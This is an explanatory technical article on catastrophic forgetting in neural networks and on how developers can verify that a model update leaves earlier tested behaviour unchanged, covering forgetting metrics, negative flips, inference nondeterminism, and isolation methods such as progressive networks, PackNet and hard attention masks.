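# Verifying that model updates leave earlier capabilities unchanged

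## How an update can undo what a model was tested for

A neural network that is trained further after testing may lose abilities it showed in the tests. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning*, credit the first formal account to McCloskey and Cohen, who showed in 1989 that networks trained on one task after another tend to lose the earlier ones. Most research since then has tried to reduce forgetting. A developer who wants to keep relying on old test results also needs good grounds for believing that a particular update did no damage. An "update" here is any change a developer makes to a deployed model's weights, structure or surrounding software after evaluating it.

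### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. The weights are the strengths of the connections between units, and they hold what the network has learned. A large language model has billions of them.

A training program sets these weights. It starts from arbitrary values, runs the network on an example and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. It then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with more examples. This procedure, called gradient descent, does nothing to protect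 behaviour that the examples do not exercise, because the loss is computed only from the examples the developer supplies.

Developers train large models in stages. Pre-training on a huge and varied dataset takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. They also fine-tune models after release to keep them current without repeating pre-training, since building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

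In continual learning, a model is trained on a sequence of tasks. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning methods for language models, gives two aims for this training, which are to avoid forgetting and to let what the model learned on one task help with another. These aims are difficult to meet because only the current task's data update the weights, whereas if a developer mixed the data for all tasks, every task would influence the weights throughout training.

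### Forgetting with two weights

Two weights are enough to show the effect. Let a model compute

$$\text{output} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

and let the earlier task consist of a single input, $(1, 1)$, with the correct answer 2. With the weights at $w = (1, 1)$ the model gives $1 + 1 = 2$, and it passes its test.

The developer now trains the model on a new input, $(1, 0)$, whose correct answer is 3. The model currently outputs 1. Since $x_2$ is zero, the gradient for $w_2$ is also zero, and training changes only $w_1$. With squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, $w_1$ goes from 1 to 1.4, then to 1.72, and eventually settles at 3, which gives the correct answer for the new input. But $w_1$ also contributes to the earlier output, which is now $3 + 1 = 4$.

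Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analysed models of exactly this kind. They give the end point of training on one example as a formula:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{y - x^{\top}w_{\text{old}}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,x$$

Here $x$ is the new input, $y$ its correct answer, $x^{\top}w_{\text{old}}$ the output before training, and $\lVert x\rVert^2$ the sum of the squares of the input's entries. In the example, the formula gives $(1, 1) + 2 \cdot (1, 0) = (3, 1)$. It also implies that the earlier output changes by the error on the new input, divided by $\lVert x\rVert^2$, times the overlap between the two inputs (the sum of the products of their entries). The overlap of $(1, 0)$ with $(1, 1)$ is 1, so the earlier output changes by 2. If the new input had been $(1, -1)$, the overlap would have been zero,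 and no amount of training on it would have changed the earlier output.

The weights $(3, -1)$ give 2 on the earlier input and 3 on the new one, so this small model can solve both tasks, and a shortage of weights did not cause the damage. Gradient descent does not find that solution because, as Evron and colleagues explain, it stops at the solution of the current task nearest to the starting weights. From $(1, 1)$, that solution is $(3, 1)$.

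Adding a separate weight would have avoided this problem. Suppose the developer keeps $w_1$ and $w_2$ fixed and adds a third weight, $v$, which multiplies $x_1$ but is used only when the input belongs to the new task. Training moves $v$ to 2, so the new output becomes $1 + 2 = 3$, and the earlier output is still 2.

| Model | Weights | Output on (1, 1), should be 2 | Output on (1, 0), should be 3 |
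|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| After training on the new input | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| Weights that solve both tasks | (3, −1) | 2 | 3 |
| Old weights kept, separate weight added | (1, 1) and v = 2 | 2 | 3 |

The last row has a price, which is that something must tell the model which task an input belongs to.

Another, older remedy is replay, in which the developer trains on the earlier data again. If training alternates between the two inputs, the earlier output, measured after each turn on the new input, runs 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25, and the error halves every round. Evron and colleagues prove a similar general result for their linear models. When the same tasks repeat in a cycle, forgetting shrinks towards zero. Without repetition, they can construct sequences of tasks in which forgetting is as bad as it can be. Replay works, at least in this simple setting, but the developer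 must still have the old data.

### How much large models forget

These proofs concern linear models and extend to deep networks only under special assumptions. For language models the evidence is experimental, and the losses range from slight to near-total.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 new facts, one at a time, and then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions that the new facts were not meant to affect. When training could change every weight, the score fell by 89%. With LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, it fell by 71%. The added weights affect every answer, so leaving the original weights unchanged does not by itself protect earlier behaviour. The score fell by 11% with the paper's own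 method, which uses a model with a large internal memory and changes only the memory slots that a new fact activates far more than ordinary text does.

This test was hard by design, since a stream of single facts is about as narrow as training data can get. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) studied the kinds of training that developers actually use. They compared almost 30 publicly available models with the versions they were further trained from, using 12 benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). They found mostly low to moderate forgetting, less than they had expected from earlier research. But in several cases knowledge of culture declined more than knowledge of other subjects, and one mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, lost a good deal in many categories. Together, the two papers suggest that the size of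 the loss depends on the training recipe, so a developer cannot assume it is small without checking.

A model may do worse on a test after an update even though it still has the knowledge being tested. Harmon and colleagues describe how a model specialised for programming may answer a question about the US president and then continue into computer code, so that the grader struggles to extract the answer. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) makes the related point that a system that learns from rewards can perform worse while its ability stays intact, because it cannot tell when the ability applies. The difference between lost knowledge and these other failures matters more to someone trying to repair the model than to someone relying on the old test report, since the tested behaviour has changed either way.

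The damage can also occur in different parts of the model from the new learning. *A Deafening Silence*, an October 2026 paper on language models trained further without their original data, traces forgetting mainly to the output weights of words and word fragments that seldom occur in the new text. It reports that a small change to the training procedure for those weights removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven model configurations. Because roughly a third to three-fifths of the forgetting remained, using a method that reduces forgetting is not enough to justify relying on the old test results.

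### Measuring forgetting, and what a score of zero can hide

The usual measure of forgetting comes from Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. Suppose a model has trained on $k$ tasks in order, and let $a_{l,j}$ be its accuracy on task $j$ after it has finished training on task $l$. Forgetting on an earlier task $j$ is the best accuracy the model ever had on it before the latest round of training, minus its accuracy now. The overall score is the average over the $k-1$ earlier tasks:

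$$F_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\Big(\max_{l<k} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j}\Big)$$

In an example from the paper, accuracy on the first of four tasks is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after training on each task in turn. Forgetting on the first task is its best earlier accuracy minus its final accuracy, or $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$. An older convention starts from the accuracy just after the task was learned, which gives $0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$ and leaves out the temporary gain from training on the second task. If forgetting was 0.1 on the second task and 0 on the third, the overall score would be the average, $(0.3 + 0.1 + 0)/3$, or about 0.13. Forgetting is negative when later training improves accuracy on a task, so gains on one task can cancel losses on another in the average.

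A model can get a low forgetting score because it never learned the earlier tasks. If it guesses on two-option questions, it scores about 0.5 at both the start and the end, so its measured forgetting is about zero. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) warns of this floor effect in reinforcement learning (training by reward). It proposes reporting the share of tasks the model had first learned to a set standard, and measuring forgetting only on those tasks.

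One can also minimise forgetting by simply keeping the model as it was, as Lin and colleagues remark, but then it learns nothing new. A claim about retention therefore means little without a figure for plasticity, which is how much the model can still learn under the limits placed on its updates. Chaudhry and colleagues measure the shortfall in plasticity, which they call intransigence. They train a reference model on the data for all tasks at once, and subtract the updated model's accuracy on the newest task from the reference model's. If the reference model reaches 0.95 and a heavily restricted model reaches 0.5, intransigence is 0.45, even if the restricted model has forgotten nothing. They find that reducing forgetting usually increases intransigence, and vice versa, because strongly protecting old knowledge leaves the model less freedom to acquire new knowledge.

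Plasticity has a second meaning in the literature. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) examines whether a model that has trained for a long time can still improve on new data within a fixed training budget. This ability can decline even when updates are not restricted. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* found that standard networks trained on many tasks in turn ended up learning hardly better than shallow networks, as many of their units fell dormant or duplicated one another. The effect may not appear with only a few tasks. For a developer who has deliberately restricted updates to protect old behaviour, the more immediate concern is how much the restriction limits new learning.

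### Why not simply test again?

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) starts from the fact that a test report describes one fixed set of weights. Once the weights change, the report describes a model that is no longer in use. This applies to safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, as much as to skill at arithmetic. Developers who can repeat every test after every update should do so.

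Cost is one obstacle to retesting a model after every update. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost of running three leading models once through each of five benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. A single pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, cost between $715 and $935. For the most expensive of the three models, one pass over all five benchmarks cost $5,699 in total, so repeating it after each of 24 updates would cost about $137,000. Costs vary greatly between benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports an average of $13 for its cheapest benchmark, and reports skipping one model on another because the run would have cost an estimated $20,000.

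Cost is a weak argument against automated benchmark testing for the largest developers, because a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model can afford it. The argument is much stronger for a small firm that adapts a model every week. Testing can be made cheaper, but with some loss of accuracy. Shi and colleagues stop an agent's run as soon as its outcome looks predictable, which saves 26% of the steps on SWE-bench Verified and shifts the measured success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to rank agents, but not to detect that an update has lowered a model's success rate by one percentage point.

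Missing data are a harder obstacle, because money may not remove it. Wang and colleagues list storage limits and privacy as common reasons developers lose access to data from earlier tasks, and Chen and colleagues raise the same privacy concern about methods that replay old examples. Both surveys discuss training data, but test examples often come from the same source, such as a hospital's patient records. A developer who had to delete the training data will often have had to delete the test data too, and then can't replay old examples or measure how much of the earlier task the model has forgotten.

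Researchers have developed two approaches to this problem. Isolation means building the model so that its output for an earlier task does not depend on anything later training changes, as with the separate weight $v$ above. Certification means letting the shared weights change, then establishing by statistical test or mathematical proof that the updated model still meets a precise specification of the behaviour to be preserved.

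## What it can mean for behaviour to stay unchanged

"Unchanged" can mean anything from the same output on every possible input to the same average score on one test. Isolation and certification establish different versions of the claim, so a developer has to choose a version and write it as a specification before anyone can check it. Six meanings recur in the research.

| Reading | What the new model must do |
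|---|---|
| Bitwise identity | Give the old model's output, down to the last bit, on every possible input |
| Equality on a stated set | Give the old model's output on every input in a set that the developer specifies |
| Closeness | On every input in the set, keep each output score within a tolerance of the old one, or keep the same top-scoring label |
| Preserved property | Give an output that meets one condition whenever the input meets another |
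| No negative flips | Get right every case that the old model got right |
| Average performance | Keep the average score on a test above a threshold |

### How the readings relate

Bitwise identity implies equality on any set of inputs. Equality on a set implies the remaining four readings on that same set, as long as the old model had the property and met the threshold. Keeping the same top label rules out negative flips wherever the label alone decides whether an answer is right. If there are no negative flips, accuracy on those cases cannot fall, so the new model meets any threshold the old one met. None of these implications holds in reverse. The weakest claim is that average accuracy meets a threshold, since a model that drops from 95% to 91% still meets a threshold of 90%.

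The two versions of closeness need separate treatment. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, state them for an old network, a new network and a set of inputs $X$. The tolerance version, called ε-equivalence, requires that

$$\lVert f_{\text{old}}(x) - f_{\text{new}}(x)\rVert < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

where the bars stand for a chosen measure of distance, such as the largest change in any one score. Top-1 equivalence requires the two networks to give the same label the highest score on every input in $X$.

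An update can preserve the label without keeping every score within a set tolerance, and vice versa. Suppose the old network scores "cat" at 0.51 and "dog" at 0.49, and the new one reverses the two numbers. Each score has moved by only 0.02, within a tolerance of 0.03, but the label has changed. If the scores instead go from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.99 and 0.01, the label stays the same but each score has moved by 0.39, far more than the tolerance allows. When every score moves by less than ε and the old top score led by at least 2ε, the label cannot change. With a tolerance of 0.03, a lead of 0.06 is enough.

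Whether a model keeps a required property depends on more than how much its outputs change. Suppose a model recommends drug doses and must never exceed 50 mg for a certain group of patients. If its recommendation for a patient in that group goes from 30 mg to 35 mg after an update, the output has changed but the property still holds. If the recommendation goes from 49 mg to 51 mg, the change is smaller but the property fails. A small change is guaranteed to preserve a property only if the old model satisfied it by a large enough margin. If the old model never recommended more than 47 mg for these patients, a change of less than 3 mg could not break the limit.

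A developer can check equality or closeness on a finite set of inputs by running both models. A set such as "every image whose pixel values lie in this range" is too large to check this way, so the developer needs a proof. Teuber and colleagues show that proving top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete for a common type of network, as earlier work had shown for ε-equivalence. Every known method therefore needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. Differential verification, which tracks the difference between the two networks layer by layer, speeds up proofs of ε-equivalence but not of top-1 equivalence.

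### An unchanged model can fail the strictest reading

Language models write one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same model should give the same text for the same prompt. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small experiment in which the text changed. The model Qwen3-8B gave one answer when a prompt was sent alone, and an answer that differed from the 58th token on when the prompt was sent in a batch of eight copies. Batches of 32 and 128 copies gave the original answer. The experiment used only one prompt, so it doesn't show how often such differences occur.

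An unchanged model can respond differently to the same prompt because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server that handles several requests together may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many requests there are. The effect on a score is usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice.

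Commercial services also do not give repeatable answers, even under greedy decoding, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The laboratory wrote replacement operations whose results do not depend on the batch size, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building them into a widely available serving system. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs also changed with the number or version of the chips, and recommends more precise arithmetic for anyone who relies on a single greedy run.

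Bitwise identity therefore requires the developer to control the serving software and the hardware as well as freeze the weights. Anyone comparing two versions of a model should first compare the old version with itself, or they may blame the update for differences that were already there.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

A model can answer 900 of 1,000 test cases correctly both before and after an update, yet fail 40 cases afterwards that it had passed and pass 40 that it had failed.

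| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 |
| Old model wrong | 40 | 60 |

The 40 cases in the upper right are negative flips, and the 40 in the lower left are positive flips. The change in accuracy is the number of positive flips minus the number of negative flips, divided by the number of cases, which here is zero. Accuracy alone only loosely limits the number of negative flips. Two models that are each 90% accurate have no negative flips between them if they fail the same 100 cases, and 100 if they fail entirely different ones.

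Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the negative flip rate, the number of negative flips divided by the total number of cases. In the example it is 4%. They compared two image classifiers that differed only in the random weights from which training began. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those disagreements are negative flips, replacing one model with the other breaks about 5% of cases for no gain in accuracy. This can happen because training reduces the average error without controlling which cases the model gets wrong.

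Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss when the new model's outputs differ from the old model's, with extra weight on examples the old model got right. In one experiment, the penalty cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% under ordinary retraining to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate stayed near 30%. Such methods can reduce the model's plasticity. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) protects the old classes by preserving the right label's lead over other labels, and warns that the model may then learn newly added classes poorly.

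Language models show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of small open models on several benchmarks. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, accuracy on 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions fell by only 0.6 percentage points, but Llama 3.1 gave wrong answers to 277 of the 951 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly. Sheng and Lu report this as 29.1% because they divide by the old model's correct answers. Yan and colleagues' definition, which divides by all questions, gives 9.2%. Even Gemma 2, which scored 14.2 points higher than Gemma 1.1 on the same questions, gave wrong answers to 217 of the 880 that Gemma 1.1 had answered correctly.

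Some of these losses are probably noise. A model that answers only a third of the questions correctly will have guessed some of those answers, and it can get them wrong later without having lost an ability. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tried to separate noise from real losses by asking each of 2,000 questions from the same benchmark ten times, with some randomness in the answers, and counting only changes too large for measurement error to explain. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 but was reliably worse on 10.3% of questions. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 but was reliably worse on 12.7%. These percentages are rough, because randomly shuffling the version labels could produce as many declines as the Qwen update had, and the paper gives inconsistent counts of the declines for Llama.

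His comparison with single greedy runs is more useful to a tester. For the Llama update, a single run per model missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. For a model whose answers vary between runs, "no negative flips" should therefore mean that the chance of a right answer doesn't fall by more than a set tolerance on any question. Checking this takes several runs per question.

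Flips can occur without a change to the weights. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures flips in systems that search a collection of documents for each query, after the developer replaces the search component with an independently trained one.

There is also a case for requiring more than an absence of negative flips. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues point out in *MUSCLE* (2024) that users learn how a model fails and work around it. If the correct answer is C and an update changes the model's answer from A to B, accuracy and the number of negative flips are unaffected, but a workaround built for A may stop working. They therefore propose counting any wrong answer that differs from the old one. Requiring bitwise identity or equality would rule out these changes, but it would also stop the developer from correcting the old mistakes.

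### Keeping accuracy while losing a property

A model update can raise accuracy and reduce negative flips but still lose a safety property. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) studied the robustness of image classifiers, meaning that an attacker cannot make them err by slightly altering the pixels. They counted the images for which an attack failed against the old model but succeeded against the new one. These made up roughly 2% to 6% of the test images, even when the new model was more robust on average.

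Trying to prevent ordinary negative flips could make the loss of robustness much worse. For one update, the researchers compared installing the new model unchanged with first retraining it, either by Yan and colleagues' method or by their own, which includes attacked images in training and penalises lost robustness.

| New model | Error on normal images | Negative flips | Error under attack | Images newly open to attack |
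|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed as it was | 12.89% | 3.34% | 40.65% | 6.30% |
| Retrained to avoid negative flips | 6.77% | 1.20% | 66.10% | 26.10% |
| Retrained to preserve robustness | 11.25% | 2.30% | 40.45% | 6.00% |

A developer who looked only at the first two columns would choose the second model, which an attacker can fool on two out of three images. Even the figures measured under attack may be too favourable, because a different attack might succeed where the tested one failed. A specification has to name each property that matters, because no score on ordinary inputs can substitute for testing that property.

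### "Can still" and "still cannot"

Evaluation reports contain findings that a capability is present, such as "the model can translate Welsh", and findings that a capability is absent, such as "the model cannot give useful help with making a weapon". An update that only adds parts affects these two kinds of findings differently.

If the old part is frozen and the system still sends the relevant inputs to it, the system can still do what the old part could do. But a finding that the model cannot do something can become false even when no old weight changes. In the small model with the added weight $v$, a report that the model could not answer 3 on the input $(1, 0)$ would have been true before the update and false after it.

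The new ability can depend on the old part of the system as well as the new part. For example, a model might have learned a good deal of dangerous chemistry but be unable to read Welsh. Testers put harmful questions to it in Welsh and get nothing useful. The developer then adds an adapter, trained only on harmless Welsh text, and the system begins to answer those questions. The chemistry was already in the frozen weights, and the adapter made it available to Welsh speakers. Testers would have missed this if they had tested each part separately.

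Most of the readings in the table do little to guard against such a gain. On a test of dangerous skills, the harmful event is a positive flip, where the new model completes a task that the old one failed. A specification that forbids only negative flips allows any number of these. Developmental safety has the same gap. *A Retention-Centric Framework for Continual Learning with Guaranteed Model Developmental Safety* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the requirement that the expected loss on each protected task not rise. A model could meet this requirement while acquiring any ability outside the protected tasks.

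A claim that a dangerous capability is absent needs a ceiling, rather than a floor, on how well the assembled system performs the task. Absence is also harder to establish than presence, which one reliable demonstration can show, because it requires ruling out every way a user might get the system to perform the task.

### When a result still holds but no longer applies

A test result can stay reproducible but lose its relevance when people start using the model for something else. Suppose a model gets 95% of routine requests right and 60% of unusual ones. If a test contains nine routine requests for every unusual one, the model scores $0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 91.5\%$. If unusual requests later make up half of actual use, its accuracy in use is 77.5%, even though it gives the same output for each request as before and a certificate of bitwise identity would be correct.

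In malware detection, for example, Angioni and colleagues note that new threats appear so quickly that developers must constantly retrain detectors. A proof that an updated detector still catches last year's malware is useful, but it does not show how the detector handles this year's. An update may also change the inputs a model receives, as the Welsh adapter would by attracting Welsh-speaking users.

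Relevance also varies between users. In Cacioli's comparison, Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but declined in physics, so the higher overall score would have misled someone who used the model mainly for physics. To find out whether an old result still applies to a particular group of users, evaluators need a recent sample of the inputs those users send. Comparing the two models on the old test set cannot provide that sample.

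## Freezing old weights and adding new ones

In the two-weight model, adding the separate weight $v$ left the earlier output at 2, because training changed nothing that went into calculating that output. The same reasoning works for a network of any size. It has three premises:

1. The weights that produce the old output stay fixed.
2. Nothing else that the output depends on changes.
3. Old inputs still reach the old part of the system.

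If all three are true, the system does the same calculation on an old input as before the update. Its output is identical, so results measured on such inputs still apply to the new version.

The argument needs no test data, so it is useful to a developer who had to delete the old test set. To check that the weights stayed fixed, the developer compares each stored value before and after the update. The other two premises are harder to check. For instance, some networks keep running averages of their internal signals, and these can drift even when every weight stays fixed. A system can also misclassify an old input as new and send it to the wrong part.

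The simplest way to keep the old weights unchanged is to save the old model and train a copy of it. This works, but the developer must store a whole model for every task. The developer must also choose which earlier model to copy, so the new one starts with the knowledge of only one predecessor.

### A new column for each task

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, proposed a design that lets a new network draw on all its predecessors. They train an ordinary network, which they call a column, on the first task and then freeze it. For the second task they add a new column with random starting weights. Each layer of the new column takes input from its own previous layer and also from the previous layer of the old column. A third column takes input from both earlier ones, and so on. For layer $i$ of column $k$, the calculation is

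$$h_{k,i} = f\big(W_{k,i}\,h_{k,i-1} + U_{k,1,i}\,h_{1,i-1} + \dots + U_{k,k-1,i}\,h_{k-1,i-1}\big)$$

Here $h$ stands for the values a layer passes on, $W$ for the weights inside the column, and $U$ for the weights on the links from earlier columns. The function $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The first subscript is the column and the last is the layer. The middle subscript of $U$ is the column the link comes from, so $U_{k,1,i}$ belongs to the link from column 1. The terms with $U$ stop at column $k-1$, so a column receives input only from older columns.

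For example, two columns might each have one unit per layer and receive an input of 2. In the old column, the hidden unit multiplies the input by 1 to give 2, and the output unit multiplies that by 3 to give 6. In the new column, the hidden unit multiplies the input by 0.5 to give 1. The new output unit multiplies that by 1 and adds twice the old hidden unit's value, giving $1 + 4 = 5$. Training can change the new column's weights and the link between the columns, but the old output doesn't depend on them.

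Suppose the developer adds a link in the other direction, from the new hidden unit to the old output unit, with a weight of 0.1. The old output becomes $6 + 0.1 \times 1 = 6.1$. If training later raises the new hidden unit's weight from 0.5 to 2, that unit outputs 4 and the old output rises to 6.4. The old column's weights are still 1 and 3, so the first premise holds, but the second fails because the old output now depends on a weight that training changes.

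Rusu and colleagues tested the design on Atari games, using programs that learn from the score. They trained columns on up to three games (Seaquest, River Raid and Pong), then added a column for a new game, and repeated this for 12 new games. Their transfer score is the average game score over the whole of training, as a percentage of what a single fresh column achieved on the same game.

| Network trained on the new Atari game | Mean transfer | Median transfer |
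|---|---|---|
| One fresh column | 100% | 100% |
| Old network, only the output layer retrained | 41% | 21% |
| Old network, every weight retrained | 133% | 110% |
| Two columns, the first random and frozen | 96% | 95% |
| Two columns, the first trained on an old game | 132% | 112% |
| Three columns | 140% | 111% |
| Four columns | 141% | 116% |

These figures measure how well the networks learned new games, not retention, which holds by construction as long as someone selects the right column.

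The four-column progressive network scored 141%, against 133% for full fine-tuning, but it had learned three earlier games and the fine-tuned network only one. With one earlier game each, the progressive network scored 132%, about the same as fine-tuning, so on average freezing the old column did not slow learning. The network with a random frozen column scored only 96%, so the gain came from what the old columns had learned and not from the extra units. All the scores are somewhat inflated, since each averages the best three of 25 runs.

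The drawback is that each new column adds more weights than the last. The tenth column needs one weight matrix per layer for itself and nine for the links from earlier columns. Ten columns therefore need $1 + 2 + \dots + 10 = 55$ matrices per layer, where a single column needs one. The lowest layer is an exception and has no links, because every column receives the input directly. If each column has 100 units per layer, a matrix holds $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$ weights, so the layer grows from 10,000 weights to 550,000. Ten separate networks with no links would need 100,000. In general, $K$ columns need $K(K+1)/2$ matrices per layer, so doubling the number of tasks roughly quadruples the number of weights.

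Running the newest column requires running all the older ones, because it uses their features as input. Rusu and colleagues found that networks with more columns relied on a smaller share of the old features, and they suggest removing the links that contribute little. A developer could safely prune the newest column this way before testing it. Pruning an old column would be another update to that column, so its earlier test results would no longer apply.

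### Dividing one network among tasks

Large networks usually contain many weights that contribute little, and a developer can give these to new tasks instead of adding columns. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, do this in the following steps:

1. Train the network on the first task.
2. In each layer, set the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. This is called pruning.
3. Retrain the surviving weights briefly to repair the damage, then freeze them.
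4. Train the zeroed weights on the next task, with the frozen weights still in use.
5. Prune and retrain the new task's weights in the same way, freeze the survivors, and repeat for each further task.

The system also stores a mask, a record of which weights each task uses. For inputs from the first task, the software treats every weight added later as zero.

| Step | Weights | Output on (1, 1, 1, 1) |
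|---|---|---|
| Trained on the earlier task | 0.9, 0.1, −0.8, 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Two smallest weights set to zero | 0.9, 0, −0.8, 0 | 0.10 |
| Survivors retrained, then frozen | 0.95, 0, −0.75, 0 | 0.20 |
| Freed weights trained on the new task | 0.95, 0.4, −0.75, −0.3 | 0.30 |
| Earlier task's mask applied | 0.95, 0, −0.75, 0 | 0.20 |

The mask keeps the unit's output on earlier inputs at 0.20, however many tasks follow. Without it, the unit would give 0.30 on those inputs as well, even though the earlier task's weights are frozen.

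However, the output was 0.25 before pruning, so pruning the network to prepare it for isolation is itself an update. Mallya and Lazebnik started from VGG-16, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection, and added three tasks: recognising bird species, car models and kinds of flower. The table gives error rates. Those for the added tasks are averages over all six orders in which the tasks can be added.

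| Task | Separate networks | Half the weights pruned at the start | Three quarters pruned at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42% | 29.33% | 30.87% |
| Birds | 22.57% | 25.72% | 24.95% |
| Cars | 13.97% | 18.08% | 15.75% |
| Flowers | 8.65% | 10.09% | 9.75% |

Pruning half the weights raised the ImageNet error by 0.91 points. On the 50,000 test images, that is a net increase of 455 errors, which means at least 455 negative flips. Test results from before the pruning therefore no longer apply, and the developer has to test the network again while the ImageNet test data are still available. After that, the ImageNet error stayed the same through all three additions. With an older method that keeps training the shared weights while trying to preserve the old responses, the error rose to 39.23%. The increase from pruning also varies by network. It was 0.45 points for ResNet-50 and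 0.04 for DenseNet-121, which are both more compact designs.

The combined model takes up 595 megabytes, compared with 2,173 for four separate networks. But it can serve only one task at a time, because each mask changes the values inside the network. To remove this limit, Mallya and Lazebnik tried freeing whole filters (groups of weights that detect one visual feature) and cutting every link from a freed filter into an old one, the same one-way rule that progressive networks use. They could free only about 30% of the filters without serious damage, which left room for one added task, and the error on cars was then 34.78%.

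Other methods never train the shared weights. In *Supermasks in Superposition*, Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) start with a network of random weights and, for each task, search for a mask that leaves a subnetwork that performs well. They report handling up to 2,500 tasks. Piggyback, an earlier method, learns masks over a fixed network that has already been trained. Neither method changes any weights, so tasks can share them freely and the network can't run out of free ones. *ImpressLearn* (2022) points out that nothing learned on earlier tasks carries over to a new one and that every task needs its own mask. A mask stored at one bit per weight takes up 1/32 of the space of a network stored at the usual 32 bits per weight, so 2,500 uncompressed masks would take up about 78 times as much space as the network.

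Wortsman and colleagues also describe storing all the masks in a memory network of fixed size. This would stop storage from growing, but adding a mask would change the weights that store the old ones. A developer would have to check that the network still returns every old mask unchanged.

### When the free weights run out

In PackNet, each new task has fewer free weights than the one before. About 134 million of VGG-16's weights can be shared among tasks. After the first pruning, 67 million are free for the second task, which keeps a quarter of them. That leaves about 50 million for the third task and 37 million for the fourth. Accuracy falls well before the free weights run out. Error on the car task was 16.00% when Mallya and Lazebnik added it straight after ImageNet, 18.34% when they added it after one other task, and 19.91% after two. They recommend adding the hardest or least related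 task first, which requires the developer to know the tasks in advance.

Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, let training decide how much of the network each task takes. Every unit gets a mask value between 0 and 1 for each task, and training adjusts these values along with the weights. An extra term in the loss discourages a task from claiming units that no earlier task has used. When the next task begins, the program scales the gradient $g_{ij}$ of each weight by the mask values of the two units it connects:

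$$g'_{ij} = \big(1-\min(a_i,a_j)\big)\,g_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the highest mask values that any earlier task gave the two units. If both are 1, the gradient becomes zero and the weight does not change. If either is 0, the weight can train freely without affecting the earlier tasks, because their masks switch off one of the two units it connects.

Serrà and colleagues compared methods on eight image datasets, in ten random orders, giving every method the same total number of weights. Their score, which they call a forgetting ratio, is 0 for a network that does as well as one trained on all tasks together and −1 for one that guesses at random. Hard attention scored −0.06, progressive networks −0.11 and ordinary training −0.66. Progressive networks forget nothing, so their −0.11 must come entirely from learning the tasks less well. Their eight columns have to be narrow to keep the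 total number of weights the same.

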